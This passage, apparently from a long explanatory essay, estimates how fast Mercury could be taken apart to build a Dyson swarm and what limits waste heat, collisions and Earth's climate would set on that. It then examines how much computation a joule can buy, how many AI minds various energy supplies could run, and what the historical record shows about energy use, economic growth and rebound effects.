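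They assume that a third of the sunlight reaches the machines as usable power and that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, at nine megajoules per kilogram. Sunlight at Mercury's distance averages about 9,000 watts per square metre, so a square kilometre of collectors delivers 3 gigawatts, of which 300 megawatts lifts 33 kilograms a second. A square kilometre of collectors weighs 3,920 tonnes, so it can lift the material for another square kilometre in about a day and a third.

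It then takes five years to turn the material into collectors and move them into orbit. If A is the area of collectors and t the time in years, the growth rate at any moment depends on the area that existed five years before:

dA/dt = 269 × A(t − 5)

After a slow start, the area doubles every seven and a half months. Its growth rate g is 1.1 a year, the solution to g = 269e^(−5g). Going from one square kilometre to the full sphere takes 55 doublings. Solving the equation shows that the mining would end after 31 and a half years, very close to the 31 years and 85 days that Armstrong and Sandberg report. The last collectors would reach their orbits five years later. This assumes that the machines launch only the half of the planet that makes good collectors. If they had to lift the waste rock as well, the mining would take nearly 36 years.

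The five-year delay affects the length of the project more than the energy needed for lifting and processing does. If that energy were ten times greater, the project would take 50 years instead of 31. With a one-year delay it would take under nine years, and with a 20-year delay about a century.

But the equation leaves out the factories, launchers and robots, which have to multiply as fast as the collectors do. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that people will eventually be able to automate any task, and point to NASA's 1980 design for a self-replicating lunar factory. They also cite a self-copying space probe that the engineer Robert Freitas designed the same year. The probe would take 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathers fuel slowly. At that pace 55 doublings would take 27,500 years, compared with 55 years at one doubling a year. No one has built a self-replicating factory,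 so the 31-year figure is how long the work would take if machinery were never short and only energy and delay limited the pace.

### Getting heat off the planet

Mining Mercury that quickly would also make it extremely hot, a problem the blogger thequantummilkman discusses in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*. Armstrong and Sandberg themselves mention worries about cooling the planet's core.

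A rough calculation suggests that waste heat is a serious constraint. Lifting Mercury's material into space would take 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume that processing and losses would take nine times as much. If all of that additional energy became heat on Mercury, and the surface stayed at 1,000 K, the planet would need more than 100,000 years to radiate it away. Nearly all the processing would therefore have to happen in space, as in the version of the plan with factories in orbit.

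Waste heat from the launchers would still be a problem. If their losses came to a tenth of the energy they gave the cargo, Mercury would need over 1,000 years to radiate the heat away at 1,000 K. The cargo could carry some heat with it, about a megajoule per kilogram if the rock left 1,000 degrees hotter. Lifting the rock takes 5.5 megajoules per kilogram on average, with less needed as Mercury shrinks and its gravity weakens. The scheme could therefore keep to its timetable if the launchers were at least 85 per cent efficient and the mining machines could work in such heat. Armstrong and Sandberg assume an efficiency of only 50 per cent for the launchers that later send out their probes, and losses that large on Mercury would be far more than enough to melt the rock.

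Lighter collectors would avoid most of this. A layer of 100 grams per square metre at Mercury's distance would take just over 1 per cent of the planet, or the top 19 kilometres of rock. The layer could not be made of Binder's plastic, because a full swarm at that distance would run at about 360 °C. Hovering mirrors at 1 AU would need less than a fifth of the mass of the asteroid belt, whose small bodies have weak gravity and a lot of surface to lose heat from.

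### Collisions

Collectors that orbit the Sun in every direction cross one another's paths at tens of kilometres a second. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, works out how long a collector on a random orbit would last before something hit it. In a thick swarm this is roughly

t = P / (2πF)

where P is the time one orbit takes and F is the share of the sphere that the collectors cover. A full swarm at 1 AU gives 58 days. Making the collectors larger and fewer doesn't help, because only their total area counts. The fragments then hit other collectors and produce more fragments. Once this chain reaction starts, Lacki estimates that it would grind the whole swarm down in a little over two days. *Dust to Dust* (2026) likewise concludes that a full swarm left unguided on random orbits "would immediately self-destruct".

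By the same formula, a typical collector would go about four years before being hit if the swarm covered 4 per cent of the sphere, and 160,000 years if it covered a millionth.

Builders of a full swarm would arrange the orbits to avoid collisions rather than leave them random. They could put each ring of collectors at a slightly different distance from the Sun, since two circular orbits of the same size always cross. The planets' gravity would gradually shift the rings, though, and Lacki finds that orbits could start to cross within millions of years. McInnes suggests using light pressure to hold the orbits in parallel planes so that they never meet. Hovering mirrors would avoid most collisions because they don't orbit.

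Armstrong and Sandberg do not see collisions as a major difficulty, because every collector has plenty of power to correct its course. This seems right for a working swarm. Lacki is mainly concerned with whether abandoned swarms could last long enough for astronomers to find them, and most of them probably could not. But the two-day estimate also means that if the guidance of a dense swarm failed, its owners would have very little time to restore it.

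### What would happen to Earth

A swarm outside Earth's orbit would not block Earth's sunlight, but its infrared radiation would heat the planet. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, Peters finds that a complete swarm would warm Earth by 140 °C. Each square metre of Earth would receive 1,361/R² watts of infrared from a full swarm, where R is the swarm's distance from the Sun in AU. At 1.7 AU this is about 470 watts, nearly twice the sunlight Earth now absorbs and far more than enough to boil away the oceans. To limit the extra heat to 3.9 watts, which would cause about 3 °C of warming, the swarm would have to be 19 AU from the Sun, near the orbit of Uranus, and would need about 350 times the area of a swarm at 1 AU.

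Peters's partial sphere is meant to keep Earth's warming below 3 °C, but this seems to require panels that radiate mostly outwards or are much more than 20 per cent efficient. At 20 per cent efficiency, the panels would have to cover a fifth of the sphere, and if they radiated equally from both faces, about 30 watts per square metre would reach Earth. That would cause more than 8 °C of warming even before feedbacks. Peters accepts that Earth would need some form of temperature control in any case.

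A swarm inside Earth's orbit would block sunlight and replace it with roughly the same amount of infrared. Earth reflects 30 per cent of sunlight but would absorb nearly all the infrared, so it would warm. An evenly spread swarm that caught 4 per cent of the Sun's light would add about 4 watts per square metre to the energy Earth absorbs. A complete swarm would block all sunlight from reaching Earth.

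The builders could keep Earth lit while losing very little energy by turning each collector edge-on as it passed between Earth and the Sun. They could not leave a permanent gap in the swarm, because every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit and collectors would keep passing in front of the Sun. At Mercury's distance, each collector would be out of use for about five hours at a time, and only around 14 in every million would be in the way at once. Earth would then receive 340 watts per square metre of infrared from the swarm on top of its normal sunlight, so it would also need a very large screen that let visible light through and reflected the infrared.

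## How much computation a watt can buy

A complete Dyson swarm would increase humanity's energy supply by thirteen orders of magnitude. If demand were mostly for more thinking, more efficient computers could meet some of it instead, because an economy's computing capacity is its power supply multiplied by the operations its machines perform per joule. An operation here means one addition or multiplication, which is most of what an AI chip does.

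### The brain and the AI chip

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Anders Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* reports a calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier, which assumes that the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell signals to another, and that each receives about one signal a second. Each signal uses 10⁻¹⁴ joules. By this estimate, the signals use 10 watts and the firing of 100 billion nerve cells uses the other 10. If each signal counts as one operation, the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 5 × 10¹³ per joule.

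The number of operations a chip can perform per joule depends on how precisely it stores its numbers. Many AI models now run on 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 different values and need much less energy to multiply than 16-bit numbers. By NVIDIA's figures, a 100-megawatt data centre filled with Vera Rubin, the company's 2026 generation of AI chips, would at its peak perform 1.4 × 10¹³ four-bit operations per joule, or 1.6 × 10¹² with 16-bit numbers. Jalapeño, OpenAI's first self-designed chip, reaches about 1.9 × 10¹³ four-bit operations per joule by the figures in Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), but that counts only the chip's own power rating.

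Chips doing real work fall well short of these peaks because moving data takes more energy than arithmetic. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and fetching a single bit from memory takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes over 500 times as much energy as using it once. Chips fetch less data by using each number many times, but some tasks allow little reuse. This is why *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that peak efficiency does not predict how much energy a real AI service will use. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, allows for these losses and for cooling by assuming 10¹² operations per joule. At that rate, the brain is 50 times as efficient as chips.

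### The Landauer limit

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. Suppose that a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and a computer resets it to 0. A system with W equally likely states has an entropy of k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The reset cuts the number of possible states from two to one, so the cell's entropy falls by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. Heat E released into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by E/T, and therefore

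E ≥ kT ln 2

The minimum is proportional to temperature, so a colder computer can erase more bits per joule. A computer in space would need larger radiators to stay cold, as the last column shows.

| Temperature | Least energy per bit (joules) | Bits erased per joule | Radiator area per watt, compared with 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
| 77 K (liquid nitrogen) | 7.4 × 10⁻²² | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 230 |
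| 30 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²² | 3.5 × 10²¹ | 10,000 |
| 4 K (liquid helium) | 3.8 × 10⁻²³ | 2.6 × 10²² | 32 million |

Refrigeration does not get around the limit. A computer at 4 K needs 75 times less energy per bit than one at 300 K, but even a perfect refrigerator uses 74 joules to move one joule of heat from 4 K to 300 K, which cancels the saving exactly. Running cold saves energy only if the computer can shed its heat somewhere cold. Whether it should then run cold depends on whether energy or radiator area is scarcer. With the same radiator area, a computer at 300 K can erase a thousand times as many bits as one at 30 K, but it uses ten thousand times as much energy.

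According to Wright's formula, a full swarm around the Sun with radiators at 300 K could erase up to 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second. This is more than the Sun's output divided by kT ln 2, because thermal radiation carries a third more entropy per joule than ordinary heat flow at the same temperature.

### How far ordinary chips can improve

Nearly all present chips use a technology called CMOS, and Ho and colleagues estimate how efficient it could become. They add up the energy that goes into switching transistors and the energy that goes into charging the wires between them:

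E = QN + cLNV²

Here Q is the energy lost each time a transistor switches, N is the number of switches (and of wires charged) per operation, c is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L is the average length of a wire, and V is the voltage. Q must be at least ten times the Landauer limit, or random thermal motion would keep flipping the bits. N is at least 30 for a four-bit operation and could be 3,000.

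Ho and colleagues draw values at random from a plausible range for each quantity and get a central estimate of the maximum efficiency of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, give or take a factor of five. That is about 340 times the peak efficiency of a Vera Rubin data centre. For 16-bit numbers, the remaining improvement is about 180-fold if energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits, as they assume.

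| Benchmark | Operations per joule | Power for 10¹⁵ operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 chips, real work | 10¹² | 1,000 W |
| 2026 data centre at peak, 16-bit | 1.6 × 10¹² | 630 W |
| 2026 data centre at peak, 4-bit | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 70 W |
| Human brain, at 10¹⁵ operations a second | 5 × 10¹³ | 20 W |
| Estimated CMOS limit, 4-bit | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 0.2 W |
| Landauer limit at 300 K, erasing 30 bits per operation | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.00009 W |

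The efficiency of leading AI chips has been rising by 40 per cent a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that rate, ordinary chips would reach the estimated limit in 15 to 17 years. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) finds a similar trend. A trillion 16-bit operations took 14 joules on NVIDIA's best chip of 2016 and 0.44 joules on its 2024 chip, the B200. At the lowest precision each chip supports, the energy fell faster, by 42 per cent a year.

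Designers cannot cut precision much further, though, because some chips already use numbers of only four bits. At 16-bit precision, efficiency may already have stopped improving. If a Vera Rubin chip draws 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, as Sharma reports, it performs about 2 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, no more than the B200. Recent gains have come from lower precision and from moving data with less energy. NVIDIA advertises up to ten times as many tokens (the fragments of text that AI models read and write) per megawatt as its previous generation produced. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as NVIDIA's earlier systems.

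### Doing the same task with less computing

Better AI models also need fewer operations for a given task, and these savings have no obvious physical limit yet. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) studied models that can run outside large data centres and found that their accuracy per joule rose 18-fold in 16 months. Better models contributed a factor of 3.0 and better hardware a factor of 5.9.

Estimates of how fast AI is becoming more efficient differ widely. The IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports a slower fall in the price of a given level of performance, by a factor of ten or more between April 2023 and March 2025. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates that better algorithms improve efficiency only 1.6-fold a year. These figures are compatible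 because Gundlach holds the size of the model and its training data fixed, while the IEA's figure includes better hardware and every kind of software saving. The tenfold rate probably reflects a young industry removing its worst inefficiencies, so projecting it for decades would be rash. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that demand for computing has meanwhile grown faster than chips have improved.

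### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies only to operations that destroy information. An ordinary AND gate outputs a 1 only if both of its input bits are 1. If it outputs a 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, so that information is lost. A reversible gate keeps enough extra bits to recover its inputs. A computer built from such gates could work out an answer, copy it, and then run the calculation backwards to reset its working memory without destroying information.

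An ordinary chip turns the energy stored in its transistors and wires into heat each time the transistors switch. A reversible chip would charge and discharge them gradually and return most of that energy to the power supply. Slower switching wastes less energy, but a reversible computer needs more chips to do the same work in the same time. That tradeoff could suit an economy with cheap factories and scarce energy but hold back one trying to double every few months.

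No AI chip on the market is reversible. Ho and colleagues leave reversible chips out of their estimate because chips would need a substantial redesign, with much more precise signal timing. Even a reversible computer would have to erase some bits to clear its errors (Wright) and to format new memory (*Energetics of the brain and AI*). If it erased one bit for every million operations, its minimum energy per operation would be a millionth of the Landauer limit. So physics sets no fixed limit on computation per joule, but going far beyond ordinary chips would require machines that nobody has yet built at scale.

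### How many minds a terawatt could run

The number of AI minds that a given supply of power could run depends on how much computing one mind needs. A "mind" here means enough computing to do one person's thinking, whether or not the machine is conscious. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. His main range ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, and he saw a small chance that it takes more than 10²¹. Sharma prefers a central figure of 10¹⁶. The estimates vary because nobody knows how much of the detail in a brain matters. Reproducing a signal that crosses a synapse might take one operation or a hundred, and many signals might be redundant.

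The physicist Lawrence Krauss once gave a far higher estimate, arguing that a computer to match the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, which is more than half of humanity's total power use. *Energetics of the brain and AI* calculates that this implies about 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second on the computers of the time. At Sharma's efficiency for 2026, a computer that fast would need 400 megawatts.

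Thermodynamics does little to settle how much computation the brain does. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts could erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Simulating the electrical behaviour of every synapse in detail would take about 10²¹ operations a second, which is close to that limit. Yet in one simple model of nerve cells, the brain erases only about one bit each time a cell fires, or 10¹¹ bits a second in total.

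AI systems provide more direct evidence, at least for the work they can already do. *Energy Use of AI Inference* estimates that a typical query to a large model takes 0.34 watt-hours, about as much energy as a brain uses in a minute. A query with 15 times as much output takes 4.3 watt-hours, or about 13 minutes of a brain's energy use. Many answers of that length would take a person longer to write, so AI already uses less energy than a brain would on some tasks. AI can also use different methods from the brain's. For example, a computer can sort a thousand names with a tiny fraction of the energy a person would need.

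The table assumes 10¹⁵ operations a second for each mind. That takes 20 watts at the brain's efficiency and a kilowatt at the efficiency of 2026 chips running real workloads. The table also assumes that all the power arrives as electricity and goes to computing.

| Level of energy use | Power (watts) | Minds at 20 W | Minds at 1 kW | Minds at 20 W per living person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's present use | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 1.3 billion | 25 million | 0.15 |
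| Humanity's present use | 2 × 10¹³ | 1 trillion | 20 billion | 120 |
| 100 times | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 100 trillion | 2 trillion | 12,000 |
| 1,000 times | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1,000 trillion | 20 trillion | 120,000 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 8.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 1 million |
| A million times | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 120 million |
| The whole Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²³ | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ |

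Across Carlsmith's main range, each figure in the 1 kW column could be up to 100 times larger or smaller, so the uncertainty about the brain's computation is greater than the 50-fold gap between the two efficiencies. Even at the pessimistic end, where each mind needs 100 kilowatts, humanity's present energy use would run 200 million minds continuously.

### Thinking at a fraction of a cent an hour

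In the podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024), the researcher Carl Shulman considers what would happen if AI could do the work of the best human professionals on 20 watts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost a fifth of a cent an hour. Millions of Americans earn more than $100 an hour for work that such an AI could do.

Shulman supposes that people harvest 5 or 10 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, which gives about a million watts per person. That could power 50,000 brain-equivalents for each person, or 10,000 robots that each use as much power as a human body. If the 50,000 worked around the clock, hiring people to do the same work at $100 an hour would cost about $44 billion a year. That figure is based on today's wages, and so many extra minds could be worth much less.

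A million watts per person comes to about 8 petawatts, more than Binder's solar film could generate on all the world's land. If fusion supplied it, the heat would have about four times the warming effect of doubling carbon dioxide. Shulman expects waste heat to be the hardest of Earth's limits to engineer around and to push industry into space. Even a hundredfold rise in energy use would allow 12,000 minds per person.

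Shulman infers from this, much as Binder does, that growth would depend on how fast the machine economy could copy itself and no longer on the number of people. He suggests that a doubling every few months could be a conservative guess. AI researchers would speed up growth further as their number rose from about 10,000 to 10 million or more.

One objection is that computing power has already grown a billionfold without speeding up economic growth. Shulman replies that computers have so far done only a small share of the economy's tasks, so each doubling of computing power has raised the industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling. He expects this to rise to a full doubling or more as AI takes over the remaining tasks. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, also asks whether greater intelligence might bring steeply diminishing returns. Shulman answers that the argument depends only on adding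 more workers of a kind that already exists. For example, Japan's larger population lets it produce more than Singapore without its people having to be cleverer.

AI doesn't have to be nearly as energy-efficient as the brain for its electricity to cost less than human labour. At a kilowatt per mind, electricity costs 10 cents an hour, and at 100 kilowatts it costs $10, still well below a professional's wage. The chip costs more than its power. Ho and colleagues note that an H100, which Shulman thinks may match the brain's computing power, sold for $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. That is 68 cents an hour for the chip and 7 cents for the power. Whether AI labour is worth buying therefore depends mostly on the chips and software. Energy efficiency matters more for how many AI workers the planet could eventually support.

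### Making things

Physical work offers much smaller savings. Extracting aluminium from its oxide takes at least 29 megajoules per kilogram, because the metal would release roughly that much energy if it turned back into oxide. The minimum for iron is about 6.6 megajoules per kilogram. The best steel and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum, and decades of engineering have barely narrowed the gap. Recycling helps, since melting scrap aluminium takes about a twentieth as much energy as making new metal, but an economy that doubles every year or two has far too little scrap to meet its needs.

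Other activities have more room to improve. The chemical reactions that turn copper ore into metal can release energy overall. Much of the energy in copper production goes into crushing rock, about 200 tonnes for each tonne of metal, and better sorting or richer ore could reduce that amount. Moving goods between two places at the same height has no thermodynamic minimum, since the energy goes into friction, air resistance and braking. Lifting cargo into space requires a minimum amount of energy, whatever launcher is used.

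The largest savings in manufacturing often come from using less material, as with Binder's thin solar film. That works for a panel that only has to last a year, but a bridge or a furnace still needs enough material to carry its load.

If ordinary CMOS chips reached their estimated efficiency limit, an economy could do a thousand times as much computing as AI does today with 70 to 140 gigawatts. The world makes nearly 2 billion tonnes of steel a year, and making a thousand times as much from ore would take at least 400 terawatts, or twenty times humanity's present energy use. An economy that did both would use nearly all of that energy for steel, unless efficient chips led it to do vastly more computing. Efficiency could not support unlimited growth in computing. Even if every chip worked at the CMOS limit, doing ten trillion times as much computing would take more than ten billion times as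 much energy.

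## What the historical record says about energy and output

Since 1820, world GDP has grown about 90-fold and energy use about 40-fold, so each joule now supports more than twice as much output. Economists have used records like this to estimate how much more energy people use as they get richer, and how much energy is actually saved when machines become more efficient.

### Two centuries of growth

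Estimates of past energy growth depend heavily on what counts as energy. The database in Malanima (2022), *World Energy Consumption*, includes food, firewood and fodder for working animals, which supplied nearly all the world's energy in 1820. Coal use rose about 300-fold between 1800 and 2000, according to figures in Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *World energy consumption 1800 2000 results*. But coal mostly replaced or supplemented wood and muscle, and total energy use per person rose only 4.5-fold, according to the same encyclopedia's *World energy consumption 1800-2000*.

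Except in the last row, the table uses a broad measure of energy that includes food and fodder, taken from *An energy-based macroeconomic model validated by global historical series since 1820* (Bercegol and Benisty, 2020). The last row gives the IEA's figures for a single recent year, which exclude both.

| Period | GDP growth per year | Energy growth per year | Change in energy intensity per year | Energy growth for each 1% of GDP growth |
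|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1920 | 1.3% | 1.4% | +0.1% | 1.1% |
| 1920–1950 | 2.4% | 1.6% | −0.8% | 0.7% |
| 1950–1980 | 4.5% | 3.7% | −0.8% | 0.8% |
| 1980–2016 | 3.1% | 1.9% | −1.2% | 0.6% |
| 2025 | 3.1% | 1.3% | −1.7% | 0.4% |

Energy intensity, the energy used per unit of GDP, rose slightly in the century before 1920. Bercegol and Benisty describe a loop in which coal smelted iron, iron became rails and locomotives, and railways carried more coal. Since 1920, GDP has grown 24-fold and energy use 9.5-fold, so energy intensity has fallen by about 60 per cent.

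Some of the recent fall comes from accounting. Enerdata, an energy-data company, notes that statisticians treat wind and solar power as 100 per cent efficient and fuel-burning power stations as 35 to 45 per cent efficient. Replacing a coal plant with a wind farm therefore lowers primary energy use even if customers use the same amount of electricity.

Do the Math reports that American energy use has grown by 2.9 per cent a year since 1650, which looks much faster than the world's growth. Most of the increase came from population growth, from only about 50,000 settlers in the colonies in 1650 to some 300 million people in the United States in 2009, when the series ends. Growth at 2.9 per cent a year over that period multiplies total energy use by nearly 29,000, but energy use per person by only about five.

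### How energy use rises with income

The elasticity of energy use with respect to income is the percentage by which energy use rises when income rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is a constant ε, then

E = cYᵋ

where E is energy use, Y is income and c is a constant. At an elasticity of 1, energy use and income grow in proportion. At 0.7, doubling income multiplies energy use by 1.6 and lowers energy intensity by about a fifth.

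Csereklyei, Rubio-Varas and Stern (2016), in *Energy and Economic Growth*, compared 99 countries between 1971 and 2010. They adjusted incomes for differences in prices and included firewood and other traditional fuels, which many earlier studies had left out. Countries with 1 per cent more income per person used about 0.7 per cent more energy per person, and this barely changed in four decades. After 1980 they found no clear change in how much energy a country at a given income used, although they had expected better technology to reduce it. Energy intensity fell mainly in countries that grew richer, and on average it rose slightly in countries that did not grow.

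This is evidence against the idea that energy efficiency improves everywhere at a steady rate whatever the economy does. It doesn't rule out that new technology saved energy, because the same improvements may also have raised incomes.

An elasticity of 0.7 describes differences between countries, but growth over time in the 99 countries as a whole implies an elasticity of only 0.4. Between 1971 and 2010, their average income per person grew by 1.8 per cent a year and their energy use per person by 0.7 per cent. Average energy intensity fell faster across the world than in the typical country because several of the largest economies, including the United States and China, began with high energy intensity and moved towards the norm, which can happen only once. Another analysis, by Semieniuk and colleagues, found an elasticity of 0.89 for most of its sample of 185 countries from 1950 to 2014.

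### Where energy use has stopped growing

Energy use normally grows more slowly than GDP, a pattern called relative decoupling. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reports that world GDP grew by 3.1 per cent a year between 1971 and 2018, while primary energy use grew by 2.0 per cent. It reports no lasting case of absolute decoupling, in which energy use falls as GDP grows, for the world as a whole, and only a few national cases, such as Britain and Denmark, over fairly short periods. British energy use per person fell by 0.35 per cent a year between 1971 and 2010. In Sweden and the United States, energy use per person has been roughly flat since the early 1970s.

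Economists disagree about whether this is a general pattern among rich countries. A 2012 study of 51 countries by Jakob and colleagues found no significant link between income growth and energy use in the developed ones. When Csereklyei and colleagues applied the same method to their 99 countries, they got an elasticity of 0.48 for members of the OECD (mostly rich countries) and 0.40 for the rest. The larger sample and better price adjustment make the second result more convincing, but a few rich countries have clearly grown without using more energy.

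Brockway and colleagues conclude that offshoring accounts for part of the absolute decoupling in countries like Britain. If Britain closes a steelworks and imports the steel, British energy use falls while another country's rises. To correct for this, researchers add the energy that went into a country's imports and subtract the energy that went into its exports. The 40-fold and 90-fold figures need no correction because they are world totals, and every import is another country's export.

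### The rebound effect

More efficient machines usually save less energy than engineers expect, because people respond to the lower running cost. Suppose a driver who burns 1,000 litres of petrol a year buys a car that needs 20 per cent less fuel per kilometre. The expected saving is 200 litres.

1. Each kilometre now costs less, so the driver travels 10 per cent further and burns 880 litres. The saving falls to 120 litres. This is the direct rebound.
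2. The driver spends the money saved on other things, which take the equivalent of 30 litres to make and use. The saving falls to 90 litres. This is the indirect rebound.
3. As many drivers buy such cars, petrol gets cheaper and the economy grows a little, so other people use the equivalent of 10 litres more. The saving falls to 80 litres. This is the macroeconomic rebound.

In this invented example, the economy loses 120 of the 200 litres it was expected to save, a rebound of 60 per cent. A rebound above 100 per cent means the improvement increases energy use. This is often called the Jevons paradox, after the Victorian economist who proposed it for coal.

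Brockway and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of the rebound across whole economies. Of these, 21 used computable general equilibrium models, which simulate how prices, wages and trade adjust after a change. Those 21 studies' estimates averaged 58 per cent. The other 12 studies used various methods, and their estimates averaged 71 per cent. The second average includes one study's short-run estimate of 90 per cent. Using that study's long-run estimate of −36 per cent instead lowers the average to about 60 per cent.

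A typical estimate is that an economy loses somewhat more than half of the energy savings expected from efficiency gains, but the uncertainty is large. In the simulations, the loss depends heavily on how easily firms can replace workers and equipment with energy, which nobody knows well. Under different assumptions of this kind, the results ranged from around 12 per cent to over 200 per cent. Brockway and colleagues give particular weight to a study of global efficiency policies that found about 50 per cent, and to a statistical analysis of American data that found about 100 per cent after four years. Most of the simulations considered efficiency gains of 10 per cent or less, so they are weak evidence about computers that become hundreds of times more efficient.

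### Does energy drive growth?

The figures so far could reflect people buying more energy as they get richer, or energy use itself making them richer. Robert Ayres and Benjamin Warr have argued for the second explanation, using a measure they call useful work. This is primary energy multiplied by the efficiency with which machines turn it into motion, heat at the right temperature and so on. A more efficient engine therefore does more useful work with the same fuel. They found that capital, labour and useful work together could account for most American growth from 1900 to the mid-1970s, including much of what economists usually attribute to general technological progress.

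Standard economics gives energy a much smaller role, because firms spend little on it. In a competitive market, a 10 per cent increase in an input that makes up 8 per cent of costs should raise output by about 0.8 per cent. Energy's share of costs has fallen from as much as 23 per cent in England and Wales in 1800 to about 8 per cent, according to Csereklyei and colleagues. Ayres and Warr reply that cost understates the importance of an input that nothing else can replace. *The role of energy in economic growth* (Hagens 2011), in the same tradition, starts from the premise that nobody can make things without energy, which is true but doesn't establish how much energy a given output needs.

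Statistical tests have not resolved whether energy use causes economic growth or growth causes energy use. Csereklyei and colleagues cite a review of this large literature that found few robust results, except that income growth leads to energy use once researchers account for energy prices. Useful work is also hard to separate from technological progress, because better machines are a large part of both. Ayres and Warr's result may therefore show that efficient machines matter to growth, which few economists doubt, without showing that more energy would have the same effect.

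The atmospheric scientist Tim Garrett makes a stronger claim. Garrett adds up the world's inflation-adjusted GDP over all of history, calls the total W, and proposes that current energy use is always proportional to it:

E = λW

If energy use is proportional to cumulative GDP, with a constant λ of about 9.7 milliwatts per 1990 dollar, then it must rise each year by λ times that year's GDP. Energy use could fall only if GDP were negative, so absolute decoupling, in which energy use falls while GDP grows, would be impossible.

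The fairly steady ratio since 1970 is weak evidence for Garrett's rule, because a total accumulated over centuries changes slowly. Yearly changes in energy use are a better test. Bercegol and Benisty's growth rates imply that average GDP in 1980–2016 was more than three times the average in 1950–1980. Garrett's rule implies that energy use should have risen more than three times as much per year in the later period, but it rose only about 1.2 times as much. Energy use fell during the pandemic in 2020, although GDP was still most of its usual size and the rule therefore implies a rise. Critics also object that the cumulative total makes no allowance for decay, so a loaf eaten in 1700 counts towards today's wealth as much as a bridge that still stands.

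Bercegol and Benisty instead propose that using energy also produces innovation. In their model, the growth rate of GDP per joule is proportional to energy use, which fits the record since about 1930 well. *The energy representation of world GDP* (2020) instead ties GDP to present energy use and the energy that went into building existing infrastructure. Extending Bercegol and Benisty's formula to 100 times the energy use of 2016 gives the absurd result that GDP per joule would grow more than sixfold every year. Under Garrett's rule, an economy growing at a steady rate would eventually stop gaining any output per joule. Each proposal fits part of the past century, but their predictions differ widely for an economy 100 times larger.

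### Efficiency against demand in AI

*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) adds an AI sector to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which researchers use to study energy and climate policy. The amount of computing depends on national income and price. In the main scenario, the energy per operation stays fixed, and AI data centres in the United States use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, or roughly a tenth of the country's electricity. The energy per operation falls in two other scenarios.

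If income grows at rate g and computing has an income elasticity of η, computing grows at rate ηg, and its electricity use rises when ηg is greater than the rate at which efficiency improves. The main scenario uses an η of 2.5, so computing grows by 5 per cent a year when income grows by 2 per cent. In the slower efficiency scenario, efficiency improves by about 10 per cent a year, so at the same income growth electricity use falls unless η is above 5. In the faster scenario, efficiency doubles every 2.34 years until 2035 and then stops improving, after which any growth in computing raises electricity use.

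Income affects electricity use far more than price does in these results. Raising η to 3.5 increases mid-century electricity use by about 146 per cent, and lowering it to 1.6 reduces it by 56 per cent. Varying the price elasticity across the whole tested range changes electricity use by at most 5 per cent.

The model shows how the balance works, but its numbers are a poor guide to rapid AI progress. In the main scenario, efficiency is fixed and electricity use doubles between 2030 and 2050, so the amount of computing also only doubles. GCAM takes economic growth as given, so AI cannot speed it up. Brockway and colleagues find that GCAM includes at most the direct rebound and some effect of lower energy prices. In an economy growing at Binder's rate of 0.48 a year, even an income elasticity of 1 would make demand for computing grow faster than chips now improve (40 per cent a year, or a continuous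 rate of 0.34).

Data centres' electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, grew more slowly until 2010 and then hardly grew until 2018, according to Koomey and Masanet in *Understanding AI Energy Use*. Masanet and colleagues had earlier estimated that computing in data centres rose 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018 while electricity use rose only 6 per cent. Efficiency gains no longer offset the growth in computing, and data centres' electricity use grew by about 12 per cent a year in the five years to 2024. In 2025, electricity use at AI-focused centres rose by 50 per cent. If those centres also became 40 per cent more efficient that year, in line with the trend for leading chips, their computing output roughly doubled.

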